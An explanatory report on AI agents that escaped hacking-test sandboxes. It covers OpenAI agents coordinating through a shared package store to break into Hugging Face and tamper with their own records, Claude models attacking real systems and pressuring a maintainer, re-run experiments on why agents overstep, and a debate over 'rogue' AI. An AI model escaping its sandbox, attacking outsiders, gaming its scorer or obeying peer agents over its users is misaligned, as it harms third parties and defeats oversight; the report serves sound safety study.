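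About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's customers can pay for, and many ran for days.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact the others. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's network that downloads software packages and keeps copies. Artifactory could reach the internet. The agents shared one installation of it, which wasn't designed to hide one user's activity from another.

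### Two months of warnings

The agents first misused Artifactory during training. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to reach the files through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, agents were getting onto the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the notes.

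In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led the staff on call to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and get further into the network. The staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June, and they used those rights until 4 July, when the volume of their activity crashed Artifactory.

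OpenAI then opened a security incident, took the installation offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and built a new installation. This erased the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the crash didn't know that the board existed or what the communication between agents meant. But the staff on call had identified the board eight days earlier.

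Erasing the messages also did not change the model. The research model was in training while agents were using the first board, and its agents made another board within about a day of the restart.

### What 1,200 agents did with a message board

The first message on what became the main board came from an agent asking for help. It had concluded, apparently correctly, that the flaw in its task could never lead to the flag. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

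Those 1,200 were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI had launched, and most of them had been given tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898) but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Even if all 198 were discussed there, at most about 15 of the other 700 were, so an agent with a task it could solve rarely ended up on the board.

OpenAI also found that the more reasoning it allowed agents, the more likely they were to use the board. An agent that can't finish its task but can keep going for days will try many things, and Artifactory was one of the few things these agents could reach.

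The agents divided up the work. The one that had started the main board was running out of budget, so it passed a file of notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more time. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It had other agents recruit volunteers that had little time left to run experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own runs. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated but agreed after others urged it to take part, reasoning that its own chances were already close to zero.

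METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, however long it ran. The group was also disorganised. Agents overwrote each other's files, ignored requests to pause and confidently predicted events that never happened. As far as METR could tell, by 13 July the agents had not found a reliable way to fool the scorer, which was their main goal.

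### Why agents that had the flag kept going

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out from published material how to produce the correct flag for any task, and one agent had confirmed the method against a real flag. The correct flag was enough to pass OpenAI's version of the test, so the agents didn't need to fool the scorer. Any agent on the board could have submitted the correct flag for its task and received full marks about two days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

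The agents continued because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got the flag. This belief was reasonable, because their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Some agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the second check, in which a judge reads the record of each run. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents gained nothing on the test by breaking into another company.

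The missing check may also explain why OpenAI's models had failed to solve only 22% of the tasks, when ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. A scorer that checks only for the flag would count a task as solved even if the model had used a different flaw.

The reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to get the test's solutions. Hugging Face came to the same conclusion in its own timeline. Schneier (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. METR, however, found that most of the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

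METR based this partly on 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It had a language model label the reasons in each agent's chain of thought. The model labeled information about the scorer as a reason for 97 agents, and solutions or records of other runs as a reason for 89. When it chose one main motive for each agent, it chose information about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check the labels closely and says the two motives were often hard to separate. These results suggest that the first explanation was incomplete but had some basis.

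### The break-in

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a flaw that exposed internal files, including passwords, on one of Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time, and in under 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access to several parts of the company's infrastructure. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private collections of source code.

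About 700 agents took part, or 58% of those that ever used the board. Of the 533 that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly.

The agents worked mostly through an outside computer. Their base was an application they had taken over from a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. They also used publicly exposed credentials to get into a few accounts on other services.

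Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, or between two and three a minute. The count starts before the break-in because it includes work on the outside computer. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Failed actions do little to set an agent back, and one success among hundreds of failures was enough here because the successful agent could post its method on the board for the others.

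The only customer content the agents reached was in five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym, which fits their focus on the test. They had access to much more, including credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging system and private network. An attacker with broader aims could have used the same access to do far more damage.

### Who noticed, and when?

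Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through a detection system that uses language models to sort through security data. The company cut the agents off on 13 July, but most had stopped by then. A large share of them, including some of the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR suspects that something outside the agents shut them down, but doesn't know what. The attack may have stayed as small as it did partly by luck.

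Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It first tried to analyse the records with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI, by contrast, had switched off its safeguards for the agents that carried out the attack.

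On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about a different intrusion exposed OpenAI's role. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's research infrastructure, where they gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. The company began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of a security incident of its own. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. Connecting the two incidents had taken nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and no OpenAI alarm had gone off about the attack on Hugging Face itself.

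### Two ledgers

People at OpenAI made the attack possible through a series of decisions and omissions:

| What people did or failed to do | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Ran the tests without the safeguards customers get | Nothing reviewed or blocked the agents' commands |
| Used a test with tasks that may be impossible | Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass |
| Trained the main model for persistence and collaboration | Agents rarely gave up and readily worked together |
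| Connected all the sandboxes to one package store | Agents had a place to meet and a route to the internet |
| Warned agents about their method but did not check it | Agents with the flag tried to fool a check that did not exist |
| Continued or restarted tests after warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | Agents had time to rebuild the board and begin the attack |

Other parts of the attack had no human author:

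| What no person directed | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| The choice of target | Inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test |
| The pooling of work | Shared passwords, tools and assignments across separate tasks |
| Continuing outside the task | Wrote that the attack was out of scope and carried on |

If OpenAI had heeded the warnings and kept the tests stopped until it understood what the agents had been doing, this attack would not have happened in July. The same model might still have caused trouble in a later test.

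The effect of the missing safeguards is harder to judge. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident. Filters that block hacking would have defeated the purpose of the test, but monitoring the agents' reasoning would not have.

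The strongest evidence that some agents knew the attack was unauthorized is what they wrote. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR looked for agents that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test and found none, although it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

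One agent stopped because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although no person had authorised anything. The model did not reliably distinguish another agent's message from its user's instructions.

Some agents refused to join. One wrote, "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical. We won't". RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's machine. Others were inconsistent about what they refused to do. One agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first flaw vetoed another's proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. It called the email social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system.

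METR also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of warning a human. It found between three and six, and none of them warned anyone. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others reasoned that they had no way to report anything, but didn't look for one.

What the agents did on their own and what OpenAI's choices contributed overlap most in how the agents pooled their work. Nobody told the agents to share passwords or directed their message board, and OpenAI had meant them to work alone. But OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate in other settings, and training had also rewarded some of its cheating. OpenAI's choices in training had therefore made something like the message board more likely.

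### What the outside investigators could check

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the warnings in May, the training that produced the behaviour, the later break-in at OpenAI itself and the quality of OpenAI's response.

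METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the account of the missed warnings relies mostly on OpenAI's own claims. OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing failures, but it could have left others out. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the agents received. METR describes the instructions only in general terms.

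OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outside investigators when making some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

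The roughly 285 transcripts available to METR on its first two visits contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR discovered only on the third visit that some agents had successfully tampered with the records of their own runs, apparently in small tests.

Many of those transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and Sol's account did not make the deception clear. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but could not rule it out. METR's reliance on Sol affects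 the findings about motives and deception more than the basic sequence of the break-in, which Hugging Face had reconstructed from its own systems and from records the agents left on the outside computer.

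## What do controlled re-runs show about why agents overstep?

The records of the Hugging Face attack show what the agents did, but not whether they would do it again or which details of their situation influenced them. To find out, researchers can restart a model from a point in a recorded run, change one detail and see whether its actions change. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both did this in autumn 2026, after Claude models attacked outsiders during hacking tests.

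### Four break-ins and a change of explanation

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. It found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real systems, and in August it found a fourth among records the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of tests, training and other work, and found nothing else as serious.

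The same outside partner had built all four tests. Each was a capture-the-flag task against a fictional target, with safeguards off. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

| Model | What went wrong in the test | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
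| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials in the task led to the real internet | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded users' data and deleted an account |
| An internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
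| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model cut off its own target by accident, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information |

PyPI removed Mythos 5's package less than an hour after it appeared, but fifteen computers had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them.

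On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. Its models had regularly called the internet a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake. By 9 September, the company blamed misalignment as well as the faulty setup, and regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It found both biased reasoning and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and records.

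If a model attacks real systems only because it is mistaken about where it is, better information should stop it. A reckless model given the same information might write something different but still attack.

### How researchers re-run part of an incident

Resampling works because the transcript is all a model has to go on. Suppose researchers take the transcript of the shop's agent from just before it deleted the customers' orders and run the model 100 times from that point. It writes the delete command in 60 runs. They then add a line to the last command result, saying that the server holds live orders, and run it another 100 times. If the model writes the command in only five of those runs, the missing information was an important cause. If it still does so in about 60, something else is causing it.

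When Anthropic wanted to follow a run for several steps, a second Claude model made up the result of each command, so the re-runs could not harm anyone. Language models also graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other. The transcript keeps everything before the restart point, so a model restarted halfway through an attack may behave differently from one that starts fresh.

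### Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence out of context

Anthropic showed each command result from the Mythos 5 incident, without the rest of the transcript, to a fresh run of the same model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh runs judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model's chain of thought had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three places, about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address the question the remaining 27%.

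Part of this gap comes from the design. The fresh runs had to answer the question, and they had not received the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave the agent in the original run good reason to be suspicious of what it found.

But it could justify only limited suspicion. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that the internet is simulated, and each new sign is three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After n signs, the odds that the internet is real are 3ⁿ to 99. Five signs make the odds 243 to 99, or a probability of about 71%. The numbers are invented, and in practice the signs are not independent, because a replica good enough to fake one website could probably fake another. Still, a model that took the possibility of such a replica seriously could have tested it, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically after it reached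 the internet.

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the PyPI plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though the model had found plenty of further evidence that it was on the real internet. The figure then jumped to about 40% after the scaffold summarised the transcript for the second time. This could be because the summary dropped some of the earlier arguments for a simulation, although the figure had fallen after the first summary.

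The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of those that Anthropic described as private notes. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the acknowledgment 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when challenged.

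Anthropic compared the model's written reasoning with its internal activity, using tools that translate that activity into words. For 234 actions, the model had written that the environment was simulated, but 44 of these had an internal signal that it was real. The tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Whatever its cause, the written reasoning affected monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews runs afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not.

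### Signs, statements and reminders

To test whether evidence about the internet being real or fake affected what Mythos 5 did, Anthropic restarted the run at action 67, when the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, and let it continue for five turns. Adding signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate information, raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Adding signs that the internet was fake made no clear difference to its actions either.

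The 88% includes runs in which Mythos 5 merely expressed uncertainty, so it does not show that the model usually concluded the target was real. Still, raising the possibility in its own reasoning was not enough to stop the model. In one run, it wrote that the site was either real or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

When Anthropic added a line to a command result stating unambiguously that the address was a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these runs, though, it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Its belief that it was in a simulation therefore had some influence on its actions. Mythos 5 behaved as though it could continue until something ruled out a simulation. When a mistake would harm strangers, an agent should instead hold off until it has confirmed that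 it is in a simulation.

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a user message reminding the model that only systems named in the task were in scope. It varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and the restart:

| Turns since the reminder | Runs that stopped immediately |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. This is unsurprising, since language models work by continuing text.

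The figures may exaggerate how quickly a reminder would wear off in practice. The turns after the reminder apparently came from the original run, in which the model had no reminder. The edited transcript would then show a model that had already ignored its instructions for up to three turns, so ignoring them again would fit its earlier behavior. In a live run, the model would usually have stopped before writing those turns. A version with three turns of harmless work after the reminder would help separate the effect of the reminder's distance from that of the model's earlier behavior.

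### Different models stopped for different reasons

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the names matched and the exercise network could reach the website. When Anthropic questioned the model at points during the attack, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. When asked who had given the authorisation, it answered every time that nobody had. Without being asked, it questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of re-runs.

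Anthropic then added different pieces of information to the transcript:

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A message to the model forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

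The business record had little effect, presumably because the model already accepted its contents. The notice addressed the assumption the model was relying on. Opus 4.7 therefore looks more careless than determined, at least compared with Mythos 5.

The research model reasoned for about 50,000 tokens about whether its internet was real and concluded that it was a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of re-runs. Later in the incident, it recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs.

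If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If the same reasoning instead carried over from one stretch to the next, the model might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Letting the model give up worked much better. Anthropic changed the model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then quit within four turns in every re-run that started from the point where it discovered its target was gone, but it quit within ten turns in only 40% of those that started from its later deliberation about the internet. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its incident, so it might not have attacked anyone if the command for giving up had worked. Providing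 a working exit also costs much less than retraining a model.

### The UK replay

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a hacking test. According to its *Incident Report*, some of the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. Unlike Anthropic's partner, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

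In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to put malicious code into software that others would install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says it caused no real-world harm.

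Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted this run just before the model submitted the code. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work, as a scaffold does when a transcript gets too long. The original summary had misleadingly called real people "personas", so the researchers first made the wording neutral. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator produced the results of the model's commands for up to 50 turns.

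The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing, so it did not necessarily submit malicious code in every run. In separate runs, they asked the model about the situation instead of letting it continue. It took about four clarifications before most of its answers stated that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

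With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", only three of 25 runs continued. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. This was a large improvement, but compliance was still poor for such a clear instruction.

Other models also attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues found this in six of the seven models they compared. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent for the others.

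The institute also examined the models' reasons for calling the maintainer simulated, and identified 15 kinds of reason that it considered clearly invalid. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. Another was the circular argument that a responsible test would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the test.

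Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the attack continue. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and the researchers were less likely to classify an argument for the true conclusion as clearly invalid. The comparison between models is better evidence. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models, so a simple lack of ability can't explain them.

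Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic separately re-ran the same incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the re-runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Because every model started from the same transcript, most of that difference must come from the models.

### Why a plain statement worked in only one replay

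Adding one line stopped Mythos 5's original plan in the PyPI re-runs, but 16 clarifications had no effect in the UK ones. The experiments differed in several ways, including where the added text appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest command result, just before the model's decision, while the institute put its clarifications in a long summary that also included a record of the attack so far. The UK runs were also much longer, which gave the model more opportunities to return to its plan.

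The starting points and the scoring differed too. In Anthropic's case, Mythos 5 was still choosing a plan, but in the UK case it had already chosen its victim and was about to submit the code. Anthropic's 0% covered only the original upload method, while the institute counted any continued attack on the maintainer. Putting the same sentence in the summary in some runs and in the latest command result in others would show how much the sentence's position matters.

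Both sets of experiments suggest that instructions work better than facts at keeping agents from overstepping. Mythos 5 often continued after receiving evidence that its target was real, but usually stopped after a recent or very explicit instruction to leave the target alone. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the second sentence is false, and a model may conclude from it that the internet is fake.

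### Are newer models better?

Anthropic and the institute also built new simulated scenarios so that models could act from the beginning instead of inheriting an unfinished attack. In Anthropic's hacking scenario, a model could succeed only by going outside the stated scope. Its sandbox scenarios gave models programming and other technical tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking the sandbox. The institute wrote 100 hacking scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

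| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Not reported |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | Not reported |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

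Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in every column. But they did worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's hacking scenario, so the figures look more like recovery from one unusually bad model than steady progress. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 probably did badly partly because its training left out some tasks designed to teach limits. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of sandbox attempts, although Anthropic's caption lists Mythos 5 as the highest.

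The rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5 scored 31% on Anthropic's hacking test and 1% on the other, partly because Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity or deceiving a person. In Anthropic's scenarios, the model running the simulation was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its transcript in 153 of its 200 UK runs, so its 8% rate may be too low.

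The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on where researchers restart it. When Anthropic had Opus 5 take one turn from a decision point in the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, but it almost always proceeded from a decision point in the research model's incident.

The scenarios are harder to interpret when a model suspects a test, because the suspicion can push the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality. In Anthropic's hacking scenario, the model correctly treated the systems or the people as fake in every run where it took a severely harmful action. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the UK runs, but wrote in 89% of them that the results it received were fabricated.

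A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test in only 2% of its runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often, and the institute can't tell whether their conduct has improved or they have become better at recognising such tests.

A low score may also reflect practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it gave mostly practical reasons for stopping, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the runs where they held back. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 more often wrote that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same tendencies might get past the obstacles and score much worse.

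Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, making the break-ins easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. None of the eight models in the table attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 from the company's cheating experiment attacked in 38% of runs.

In September, Anthropic thought that the behaviour in its incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, when nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But most of the models sometimes tried to get out of the sandbox in scenarios that involved software engineering and data work, which makes that view less reassuring. By October the company was more cautious, and The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes it as saying that the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these". Anthropic does not know how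 often real work gives an agent an impossible task or leaves its permission unclear.

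## Did the agents go rogue, or did they do what they were told?

People who argue about whether the agents "went rogue" often mean different things by "rogue". Buckley was talking about motives when he told Live Science that the models had not attacked Hugging Face "while twirling their digital moustache". Hobbhahn uses the word for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. Samuel Hammond, whom Alexander cites in Astral Codex Ten, reserves it for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

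The July attack fits Hobbhahn's meaning of "rogue" but not Buckley's, because the motives METR found mostly concerned passing a test or helping other agents. It only partly fits Hammond's. The agents escaped their sandboxes and often tried to get past automatic security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

People can agree on a definition and still disagree about what kind of failure this was. Newport has made the most detailed case that it was only bad engineering.

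### Newport's argument

Newport developed the argument over three posts in the summer of 2026. In outline, it runs:

1. A language model only produces text.
2. The text is plausible, meaning that it could have appeared in the training data, but norms about what people ought to do don't guide it.
3. A scaffold that executes such text for days, with powerful tools and no supervision, will therefore act erratically.
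4. The break-ins are therefore evidence of neither intent nor a surprising new capability.

He compares these systems to a dog with a weedwacker strapped to it. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, people conclude that it was stupid to attach a dangerous tool to an unpredictable animal, not that the dog has gone rogue.

A model only produces text, but that text can cause harm once a scaffold runs it as commands. Casey Newton points out in Platformer that a company under attack probably won't care whether the attacker is sentient or where it got the idea.

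In his July post, Newport also called malicious intent a "nonsensical notion" because of the models' static architecture. A model's internal settings stay the same throughout a run, but a chess program doesn't change during a game either, and it still plays to win. The July agents could also maintain a plan in text outside the model, as one did when it passed its notes to a successor.

The claim about norms is harder to assess. In Newport's example, a boss asks a junior engineer to attack a test server. The engineer would never steal the answers instead, because the exercise is obviously meant to assess the server. A language model might suggest stealing them, perhaps because its training included many riddles with unexpected solutions. Newport accepts that post-training makes some outputs more likely than others, but thinks it is much too crude to teach human values.

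Yet many of the July agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, so they apparently understood what the engineer understands, but they attacked anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, relays similar findings from the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of the institute's tests, and at least half the time it had noticed the constraint it was breaking. These models seem to fail to follow rules even when they recognise them.

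An agent that generates plausible text can also follow rules, because obeying is a likely continuation when a user has just told it to stay within the task. In Anthropic's re-runs, a fresh reminder stopped Mythos 5 in most runs, and OpenAI greatly reduced attacks on outside systems by changing the scaffold and the standing instructions. The models respond to norms in their prompts, but not reliably enough for an agent with access to other people's computers.

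The choice of model matters too. Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of the institute's tests, less often than Sol, and the models that Anthropic restarted from a single transcript of the UK incident differed from one another far more. If the loop were the main cause, swapping the model should change little. Newport could answer that he never claimed all models were equally unpredictable. But if training accounts for the difference, better training could make such agents safer, and he dismisses that possibility too quickly.

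### Were the agents erratic?

Some of the agents' behavior was erratic. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another used almost no evidence to predict when their environments would next restart, and was wrong.

But the agents also learned from their mistakes. When they first noticed these restarts, they blamed a shortage of memory, then dropped the idea as counterexamples came in. One agent tried to force a restart and never came back, and others posted warnings not to repeat the test. Eventually an agent built an automatic log to record when restarts happened. The agents looked like a badly run, overconfident research group, but they were working on a problem and making some progress.

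Individual agents could also be careful. One suggested that agents leave behind a small program to report on the scoring process after their runs had ended, and several others tried it. When the first agent's turn came, it had a more ambitious version ready, which it estimated would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%. It deleted the program minutes before submitting its answer. The estimates may have been guesses, but deleting the program was sensible given those estimates.

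Newport's account of a goal getting garbled as it passes through thousands of prompts doesn't fit this case well. In July he had called the plan to attack Hugging Face "quirky (but rational)", which seems closer to the truth. He also cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI staff were "unsurprised" by the attack. If the staff half expected it, this kind of behaviour was fairly predictable, though its details were not.

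Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says the agents organised themselves into a "sprawling hierarchy", which is partly right. METR traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that only nine had at some point received work that originated with the main coordinator, so it did not direct all of them. METR also warns that the language model it used to read the transcripts may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

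### The correction about swarms

After the August reports, Newport described an "agent swarm" as a way to keep prompts short by handing steps to sub-agents. Many coding agents work this way, but readers told him that the July agents were separate runs that had found each other.

On 1 September he added a correction, accepting that OpenAI had run "many hundreds of independent prompt loops". The real number was in the tens of thousands, and about 1,200 of those loops met on the board.

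The correction matters for Newport's argument because in the original account programmers arranged the cooperation when they wrote the scaffold, whereas in the corrected one no program directed the agents to work together. Newport suggests that their communication was still somewhat to be expected, because OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model to cooperate. That is a good explanation, but it depends on how OpenAI trained the model, while in his main argument he blames the loop.

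His readers then argued about whether the cooperation was "emergent". One said that hundreds of agents with separate tasks and no manager had steered themselves towards a common aim. Another replied that collaboration is not emergent in a model trained to collaborate.

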